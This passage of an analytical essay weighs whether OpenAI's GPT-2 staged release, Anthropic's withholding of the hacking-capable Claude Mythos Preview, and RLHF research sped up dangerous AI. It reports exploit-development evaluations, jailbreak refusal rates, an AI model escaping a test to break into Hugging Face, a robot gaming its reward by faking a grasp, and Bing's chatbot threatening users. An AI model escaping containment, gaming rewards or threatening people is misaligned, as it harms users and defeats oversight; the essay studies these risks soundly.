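Holding GPT-2 back was still defensible. In February 2019 nobody outside a few laboratories had used a model this fluent, OpenAI said openly that it might be wrong, and the delay did other people fairly little harm. OpenAI could also reverse the decision at any time, as Collingridge would have advised. The final three months are harder to defend on safety grounds, because by then, according to OpenAI, it was continuing partly to give others an example of a full staged release.

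OpenAI did better on the research direction, which was to train ever larger language models on ever more text. It correctly predicted that people would use such models for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It is still unclear whether the harm has been serious enough to make its overall judgment correct.

The staged release did nothing to slow that direction down. Clark recalls that the staff saw in GPT-2 all the successors they could build just by scaling it up, and the technical paper, which OpenAI published on the first day, showed how performance improved with size. As Bostrom points out, a demonstration can encourage imitators. For anyone worried about later models, the paper was therefore probably more hazardous than the parameters, which OpenAI held back. Withholding the paper might not have helped for long, since Google researchers had described a related model a month earlier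 and suggested that it could write long, realistic articles. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that nobody could control this research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole".

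## Was Anthropic right to hold back Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was very good at breaking into computers, whereas OpenAI had held back GPT-2 because it wrote fluent text. Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Nine weeks later the company released a successor to the public, with safeguards, and at least one prominent critic said this proved the alarm had been hype.

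### What Anthropic found and feared

To break into a system, an attacker has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in the software) and then develop an exploit (a way to use that flaw to do something the software shouldn't allow). Mythos Preview could do both, often without human help. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

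The jump was clearest in a test where models tried to turn already-fixed vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the test left out some of the browser's usual protections, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when the testers removed those two bugs.

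Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme for defenders, warned that such abilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely, and could make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive". Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they had from earlier tools that test software automatically. But they thought attackers might have the advantage for a while if AI companies released their models carelessly. None of these forecasts gave probabilities or estimated how many attacks to expect or how long the dangerous period would last, so they are about as hard to score as OpenAI's list of misuses.

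Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

Anthropic's own safety rules did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview. The company has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy for managing catastrophic risks, but according to a footnote in the system card, the decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from models acting against their developers' intentions, and from automated research, and concluded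 that catastrophic risks remained low. The system card covers hacking in a separate chapter.

So the company had written down in advance which dangers would call for special measures, and then held back a model over a different one. Its willingness to use judgment is to its credit, but the episode suggests that it is hard for anyone to list the right dangers beforehand. Because this danger wasn't on the list, outsiders also had no published threshold to check the decision against.

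### Had anyone seen it coming?

Anthropic had an easier job than someone judging a research direction, because the model already existed. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February and could measure what it did. In terms of Goldstein and Sastry's three stages, Anthropic had evidence of performance, including a comparison with older models, as well as evidence of plausibility.

Judging the research that led to Mythos Preview would have been much harder. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. Its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made it better at fixing flaws. A review board that looked only for hacking research would have found nothing to stop. To prevent the danger, it would have had to object to making AI better at programming, which is one of the main things customers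 pay for.

AI has become better at hacking faster than people expected. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has measured models' hacking skills since 2023. One of its measures is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, then substantially beat both trends. They did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly.

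Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, based the estimate on about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development. Someone who had extended the trend would have expected a model like this in about November 2026. That would have been a respectable forecast, but Epoch calculated the trend afterwards, and nobody seems to have published it in advance.

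A seven-month error matters a lot when a forecast is meant to help get software fixed in time. A month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but any defender who expected the same of the next model would have been badly prepared.

### Was the model as dangerous as Anthropic said?

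*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's independent test of the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

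However, the simulated network was an easy target because it had no staff defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In another outside test, described in the system card, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software.

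Epoch found that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but it was much less clear how far it surpassed earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. The companies in Project Glasswing did find many vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models like Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks.

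But those companies were also searching much harder than before, with up to $100 million of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports on two studies in which small, freely available models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased. These studies are weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is usually easier than finding it in a huge program.

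The results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are more telling. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. If other projects had been searched as thoroughly, the spike in April and May might have been much smaller. Even so, Epoch concluded that the danger was not "just hype", and that if everyone had these abilities, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

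This fits Anthropic's account of its reasons. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. The claim that it can do this also has the strongest independent support.

### How long did the head start last?

Anthropic could hold back only its own model. Within about three weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests of individual hacking skills and also finished the simulated company attack, according to The Decoder. Some people then said Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch explains that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On harder tests, the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

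Still, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and no cyber catastrophe followed. This is probably the best available evidence that a general release of Mythos Preview would have been less harmful than Anthropic feared. It isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.5 was weaker at the skill that mattered most, and the public version had safeguards, which AISI's testers had switched off for their tests. In April, Anthropic said it still needed to develop safeguards that could block its models' most dangerous outputs.

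Safeguards matter much less for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and modify them to remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

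On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with the parameters due to follow by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found K3 well below the leading models. In a test on 41 vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, whereas the best models did so for about 20. But it finished the simulated attack on a company once in ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. K3's safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

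Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and the model's parameters in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the parameters. Yet in December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model did about as well as Mythos Preview's successor on three new simulated networks with stronger security. This would be expected if hacking ability comes mostly from general programming skill, because removing hacking examples leaves that skill in place.

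Defenders therefore had about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of a comparable model that anyone could download. Moonshot would probably have needed several months to catch up anyway, so Anthropic did not create all of that time. But it did prevent criminals from using Mythos Preview itself during those months. It also used the model to help defenders, which OpenAI never did on any scale with GPT-2.

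### The June release

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms, with different safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Claude Fable 5 went to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests to Fable 5 for help with certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes in response to harmless requests.

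Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, thought the release showed that the warnings had been hype. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he points out that two months after the panic, the world had not ended and Anthropic no longer treated the model as too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's valuation had jumped in the meantime. He also notes that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had since moved to Anthropic, and he accuses them of repeating the same routine of "scare, hype" and eventual release for seven years.

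Marcus is right about the incentive, because warning that a product is too powerful to sell also advertises it. Anthropic also did most of the early testing itself. For both reasons, the results from AISI and Epoch deserve more weight than Anthropic's announcement, but those results largely support what Anthropic said about exploits.

The rest of his argument is weaker. The absence of a disaster between April and June is little evidence of what a general release would have done, because there wasn't one. Anthropic also didn't decide in June that the hacking abilities were safe to share. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company as saying that without safeguards people could misuse the model "to cause serious damage". In April, Anthropic had said that it wanted to release models of this class eventually, after trying out new safeguards on a less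 dangerous one. The June release followed that plan, though surprisingly quickly.

Anthropic's defenders can also say that the partners had used the two months to fix their software, but this can only be part of the answer. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic gave them up to 135 days after each report before it would publish the details, so a flaw reported on the day of the announcement could have stayed unfixed until 20 August. Fixes also protect only the users who install them. The safeguards must therefore have provided most of the protection in June.

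It is hard for outsiders to judge how effective safeguards are. OpenAI tested its own models on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of these requests for forbidden hacking help, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so it may still stop an attack when the model fails to refuse. But a patient criminal can try many prompts, and a company that relies on safeguards is assuming it will notice.

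### Did the attacks come?

AI has carried out some autonomous hacking since April. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August suspected Chinese government hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. A month earlier, an AI model had escaped from a test and broken into the company Hugging Face, though this was an accident and not the criminal misuse Anthropic had warned about.

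Booz Allen, a consultancy that does a lot of security work for the US government, has a commercial interest in the threat. It is also unclear whether the suspected Chinese hackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview or how much damage they did. AI-run attacks also predate Mythos Preview. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large spying campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. So the evidence supports the claim that people would use AI to attack computers, but it doesn't show the surge in destructive attacks that Anthropic feared, though some attacks have surely gone unreported.

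Newer models have since outperformed Mythos Preview. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level, which includes building working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help. The testing company Irregular measures whether models can carry out complete attacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 59% success rate for that model, while Epoch lists 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5 on the same test.

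On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. This one had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, so part of the reassurance from April, that the model had beaten only a weak target, no longer applies to the best models. (AISI again switched off the safeguards.)

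OpenAI nevertheless released these models to the public with safeguards. Either companies have become much better at safeguards since April, or they now accept risks that Anthropic would not accept then, or both. Accepting those risks would repeat the weakness of GPT-2's staged release, in which nobody had to judge the small steps as a whole.

### Hit or false alarm?

Anthropic warned that serious harm would follow if everyone could use Mythos Preview without adequate safeguards. That warning is unresolved because Anthropic held the model back. The parts that outsiders could check have mostly proved correct. The model could do what Anthropic said it could, at least in developing exploits, and rivals did catch up within months. Nobody has shown that a general release would have led to enough extra attacks to count as serious harm.

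The decision itself looks right given what Anthropic knew in April. It had measured a sudden jump in a dangerous skill, it knew of thousands of unfixed vulnerabilities in software that almost everyone uses, and it did not yet have safeguards it trusted. By comparison, waiting did little harm to most people, who went without a better general-purpose model for nine weeks. It did more harm to defenders outside the programme, such as small software companies, who couldn't use the model to check their own code. Anthropic didn't open a broader scheme, with three levels of access, to qualifying security professionals until October.

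Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as capable as Mythos 5, and criminals can download it and remove whatever safeguards it has, so its release is closer to a test of Anthropic's fear. If destructive attacks rise sharply over the next year and investigators trace them to models like this one, that fear will look justified. If they don't, the alarm may have been exaggerated, or the months of fixing vulnerabilities may have worked. To find out which, someone would have to check whether attackers were trying to exploit the vulnerabilities that Project Glasswing had closed.

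## Did RLHF speed up dangerous AI capabilities?

GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were finished models, and the companies that built them had to decide who could use them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a harder case because it is a whole research direction and its developers were trying to make AI safer. If its critics are right, RLHF had a large capability side effect, meaning that work aimed at safety also increased what AI systems can do.

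### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, gets a numerical reward, and gradually does more of whatever earns high rewards. This works well for a game with a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how well a robot has cleaned a table. If the formula is slightly wrong, the system may earn a high reward by doing something nobody wanted.

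Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgment. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained simulated robots and Atari players by repeating three steps:

1. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
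3. The system practises earning as much predicted reward as possible, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

The reward model gives each clip a score, r. A formula like the one behind chess ratings turns two scores into a prediction:

Chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

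People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, since the reward model scored the rest. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took someone less than an hour to make. The researchers got a clumsier backflip from a reward formula they spent two hours writing.

Both companies presented the method as safety research. DeepMind (2017) explained that a goal that is even slightly wrong could lead to "undesirable or even dangerous behaviour", so it would help if nobody had to specify the goal in advance. OpenAI also reported an obvious weakness, which is that RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

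Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, and say their main contribution was to make it work with modern deep learning on much more complex tasks. Other people already had the basic idea and might have scaled it up later, which would reduce the counterfactual effect of this work.

### More useful or more able?

The most famous evidence that RLHF made language models more useful comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). The OpenAI team started with GPT-3, which continued text well but often didn't do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt in a larger set, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the model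 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation. Without such a penalty, a model tends to learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

The result was InstructGPT. People preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The last stage of training the largest version used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

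People preferred the small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size because it tried to do what they asked, even though it could do much less. Their preference therefore doesn't show that RLHF made the small model smarter than the large one. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) shows the difference in ability with a simple test in which models had to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT only 2.5%. The largest InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time, slightly less than GPT-3 without the extra training.

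OpenAI found something similar with a later model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. Some scores rose and others fell. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, went from 57.5% to 67.5%, while SAT maths went from 91.4% to 86.2%. Multiple-choice exams are a narrow test, and OpenAI said it was hard to compare the two versions fairly on written answers. But if RLHF had added a lot of knowledge or reasoning ability, the average should have moved more than 0.3 points.

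RLHF therefore seems to have mostly given people easier access to abilities the models already had, which can still be dangerous. An expert could get useful work out of GPT-3 with careful prompts, and InstructGPT let people without that skill do the same. Ouyang and colleagues warned that models which follow instructions better are also easier to misuse. When they told InstructGPT to write something toxic, the text was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

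Easier access also makes a model worth more money, and that money funds research on more capable models. Most of the dispute about RLHF is about this indirect effect.

### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, left OpenAI in early 2021. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

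He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system (to make it do what people intend) is to have people rate its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge the work of a system that understands far more than they do. But the proposed fixes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also involve learning from expensive human evaluations. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people could study how it fails.

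Christiano gave several reasons to think the side effect was small. He said RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought somebody would have developed RLHF anyway by the time it mattered commercially. He also thought that holding it back would create an overhang, in which people underestimate AI for longer and progress then jumps when they find out what it can do. One commenter answered that people could use the extra time to decide not to rush.

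Christiano wildly guessed (his words) that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. The estimate covers his own contribution, including his part in early language model training, but not RLHF as a whole, which many other people worked on. It also ends two years before ChatGPT was released.

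Christiano also wrote that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, and did not claim that RLHF work is good just because it is called alignment research. He listed kinds of work he thought would qualify, such as training models to answer correctly where people can't easily check the answer. He also suggested an argument that he considered better than the one his critics were making. He said most of the follow-up research he had in mind only started working well with models stronger than GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and done something more useful in the meantime.

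### The $10 billion objection

The best-known reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He estimated that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, which he called approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

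This last claim is too strong. The model behind ChatGPT was substantially more capable than the original GPT-3, and anyone could chat with it for free on a website. Christiano thought these changes mattered much more than RLHF, and that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The InstructGPT paper had been public for almost nine months when ChatGPT was released, and it had not started a boom.

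But there is evidence that imitation is a worse substitute than Christiano suggested. When Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' answers, people preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Christiano was thinking of a stronger substitute, text-davinci-002, and said the comparisons he had seen with its RLHF-trained successor showed real but modest differences. However, another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the answers that human reviewers rated highest. This method also learns from human feedback, though without a reward model, so it isn't clear that text-davinci-002 would have existed without RLHF research.

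A chatbot also has to avoid embarrassing the company that sells it, and average preferences are a poor measure of that. Journalists often provoked corporate chatbots into saying something racist, and the company would then withdraw the chatbot or promise to do better. The blog Astral Codex Ten noted that RLHF was OpenAI's main strategy for preventing this in ChatGPT. Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, showed what happens without RLHF. The Bing example is weak evidence, because it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly.

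They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Habryka said that by the time of ChatGPT, no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the project if someone had argued forcefully that it was speeding up AI. So RLHF would probably have arrived a little later without Christiano, but it might have taken much longer if no one had worked on it for safety reasons.

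Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were fairly close once they converted the $10 billion into time, though they had begun by calling each other's views confusing and unreasonable. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023, broadly defined, was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that. He thought powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka thought it would arrive about 8 to 16 weeks later, because the new money was aimed more directly at very powerful AI and more companies had joined the race. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share must be smaller.

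### How many months?

A simple calculation helps show which assumptions matter most. Suppose that without safety researchers' early work on RLHF, a product with ChatGPT's effect would have arrived some months later. During those months, the real world had more AI investment than the world without early RLHF. If progress is proportional to effort, then:

Months of acceleration = months of delay × extra effort during the delay

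The delay and the extra effort are both assumptions. The table uses delays of one month (if imitation works nearly as well), six months (if another company soon develops RLHF) and 24 months (if hardly anybody else tries). It uses the 2% and 5% from the discussion for the extra effort, as well as 25%, which is the 5% multiplied by five. Five is the upper end of Habryka's guess that each dollar ChatGPT attracted sped up powerful AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment.

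| Assumed delay without early RLHF work | 2% extra effort | 5% extra effort | 25% extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02 months | 0.05 months | 0.25 months |
| 6 months | 0.12 months | 0.3 months | 1.5 months |
| 24 months | 0.48 months | 1.2 months | 6 months |

The results range from less than a day to half a year. The middle row, which puts the acceleration between about four days and six weeks, seems the most plausible. Imitation was a noticeably worse substitute for RLHF, but by late 2022 several companies had strong language models and good reason to make them pleasant to use, and the idea of learning from human ratings had been published a decade earlier. If only safety researchers would have pursued RLHF, the bottom row applies, and the effect could be several months.

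Doubling research spending usually less than doubles progress. The formula doesn't account for this or for Christiano's overhang, and both would make the true figures lower. But if early investment attracted more investment later, starting the boom six months early would have left AI companies richer for years afterwards, and the figures in the table would be too low. The formula also leaves out the harm of having more companies in the race, which worried Habryka even more than the lost time.

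The defence that others would have developed RLHF anyway also has a problem. One critic told Christiano that, if this were true, his work achieved nothing good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, which is true, but it matters for the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF arrived six months early, safety researchers got six extra months to study it, and the world may have lost up to six weeks of preparation time. That looks like a good trade if the research was useful. If the whole approach can't work on very powerful systems, as some of the critics believe, most of the benefit disappears, and Christiano conceded that this would be a pretty powerful argument against RLHF. So the number of weeks lost may matter less than whether learning from human evaluations was the right approach to safety.

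### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In 2023 the argument was mostly about chatbots. Since then, AI companies have made much more use of reinforcement learning that rewards results a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem or a program that passes its tests. *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book's course attributes most of a model's knowledge and broad abilities to initial training on large amounts of text, and richer, more flexible answers to RLHF. Training on checkable answers makes the model better at such questions, and this improvement can carry over to complex tasks it performs as an agent.

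If RLHF led to training on checkable answers, it could have advanced capabilities much more than the chatbot argument suggests. But reinforcement learning with automatic rewards is older than RLHF. Christiano and colleagues observed in 2017 that the field's recent successes had come on tasks with well-specified rewards, and they developed RLHF for tasks without them. In that sense, training on checkable answers returns to the older approach.

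RLHF probably made it easier to train language models with checkable rewards. Its developers had to work out how to run reinforcement learning on large language models, and Christiano recalls that OpenAI's first project of this kind, completed in 2019, required a lot of new infrastructure. Companies with RLHF systems could change the source of the reward and keep much of the rest. Nobody seems to have estimated how much time this saved them. The time saved may have been small, because checkable rewards are a natural idea for maths and programming, but this is the part of RLHF's effect on capabilities that the 2023 discussion could most easily have underestimated.

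Researchers still disagree about how much new ability this training creates. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports how often a model's first answer to school maths problems was right, and how often at least one of 32 answers was right. When the model was trained in the usual order, first by imitation and then by reinforcement, the reinforcement stage improved the first answer but made it less likely that any of the 32 was right. The model had become more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, but its answers had become less varied. This did not hold for every way of training the model, so the experiments don't support a general rule that reinforcement learning adds nothing new.

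Even if RLHF only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, that can matter a lot in practice. A model that completes each step of a task 90% of the time will finish 20 steps in a row only about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. Someone who needs the whole task done might reasonably call that a new ability, even if the model could already do every step.

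### What did the researchers get wrong?

Christiano and colleagues correctly expected RLHF to make AI more useful, and presented this as an advantage. They wrote in 2017 that learning goals from people could "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", and called their result a step towards practical uses. If anything, some people were too pessimistic about how practical it would be. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) said that more complex tasks, such as sending emails, would need more human feedback and could be expensive. Five years later, about 40 contractors were enough for InstructGPT.

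Christiano's technical forecasts that failed were about the research that would follow. He had planned to have RLHF working on language models by the first half of 2018, and says this schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic. He also expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models of a few billion parameters, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. These mistakes made the work look better for safety than it was, because its benefits depended on follow-up research that took longer than he expected.

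The 2017 paper mentions neither chatbots nor language models, but Christiano, its lead author, already had language models in mind, so he was not completely wrong about the product. He did underestimate the market. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users after two months, and investors and rival companies responded. Habryka says he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI, though he adds that he might be misremembering the details. By his account, Christiano doubted the effect would be so large, because otherwise commercial researchers would already have been working on it. If that is right, Christiano assumed companies would have noticed an opportunity that they had in fact overlooked. But Habryka was also surprised by how fast ChatGPT grew, and raised his estimate of its impact by half.

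There was a clear sign of RLHF's commercial value before ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in March 2022 that RLHF did more to make models helpful to OpenAI's customers than a hundredfold increase in size, and was currently a better investment than training larger models. They meant this as good news for safety, since companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that pays for itself, but anyone worried about speeding up AI should have read it as a warning for the same reason.

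*What just happened?*, a critical retrospective, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of alignment research towards improving capabilities, and finds very few public discussions of the problem from before ChatGPT. Its author admits strongly downvoting one critical post, probably out of fear that the safety community would alienate OpenAI. If others shared that fear, the lack of objections was poor evidence that safety researchers had considered the danger and judged it small.

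Jan Leike, who helped write the 2017 paper and later co-led OpenAI's alignment team, has a much more positive view. Leike (2026) recalls that when he started, perhaps a dozen people worked on alignment, as a side project, and says that using RLHF on language models made the field "a lot more practical". He is hardly a neutral judge, but this is the benefit that Christiano had hoped for. Both retrospectives could be right, because RLHF gave safety researchers something to experiment on and also gave companies something to sell.

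Nobody yet knows whether it was right to judge RLHF safe enough to pursue, because that depends on whether getting powerful AI a few weeks earlier will make the difference between a good outcome and a bad one. The narrower forecast that RLHF would not matter much commercially before others developed it anyway looks wrong.

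## Can the capability side effects of other safety research be foreseen?

Critics have blamed safety research other than RLHF for speeding up AI, including research on how models improve with size, how they work internally and how to test them. In each case, knowledge that might make AI safer could also help people build more capable AI. Some researchers have proposed ways to spot such side effects beforehand, and one organisation was worried enough to stop publishing most of its work.

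### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and other researchers working with OpenAI measured how language models improve as developers use more parameters, text and computing power. If developers divide the computing power sensibly between a larger model and more text, the model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve:

error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the error by about 11%. Curves like this are called scaling laws. They let people estimate how well a very large model will predict text before anyone trains it.

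Scaling curves appeal to safety researchers because people can prepare for a more capable model if they know roughly when to expect it. But investors can use the same curves to see that more money will buy a better model, and engineers can use them to decide how to spend that money. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that had taken about as much computing power to train.

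Getting the scaling law right clearly improved capabilities. It is harder to say how much of that gain was a side effect of safety research, because people also had commercial and scientific reasons to study scaling. Kaplan and Amodei later helped found Anthropic. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, mentioned the importance of "figuring out the right scaling laws" in Anthropic's competition with OpenAI. This was only a passing remark, and companies with large training budgets would surely have measured the curve eventually.

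Scaling laws therefore probably sped up AI somewhat, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much. The side effect was easy to foresee, since a formula that links spending to performance is obviously useful to people funding AI.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. In mechanistic interpretability, they trace the computations that produce an answer. If this worked well enough, overseers could look for signs of deception in a model's workings instead of trusting what it writes. Some worry that understanding a model would also help engineers improve it.

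The best-documented example began with Anthropic's 2022 work on induction heads. An induction head is a part of a language model that finds where the current word last appeared and predicts the word that followed it. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". The researchers argued that induction heads might explain much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

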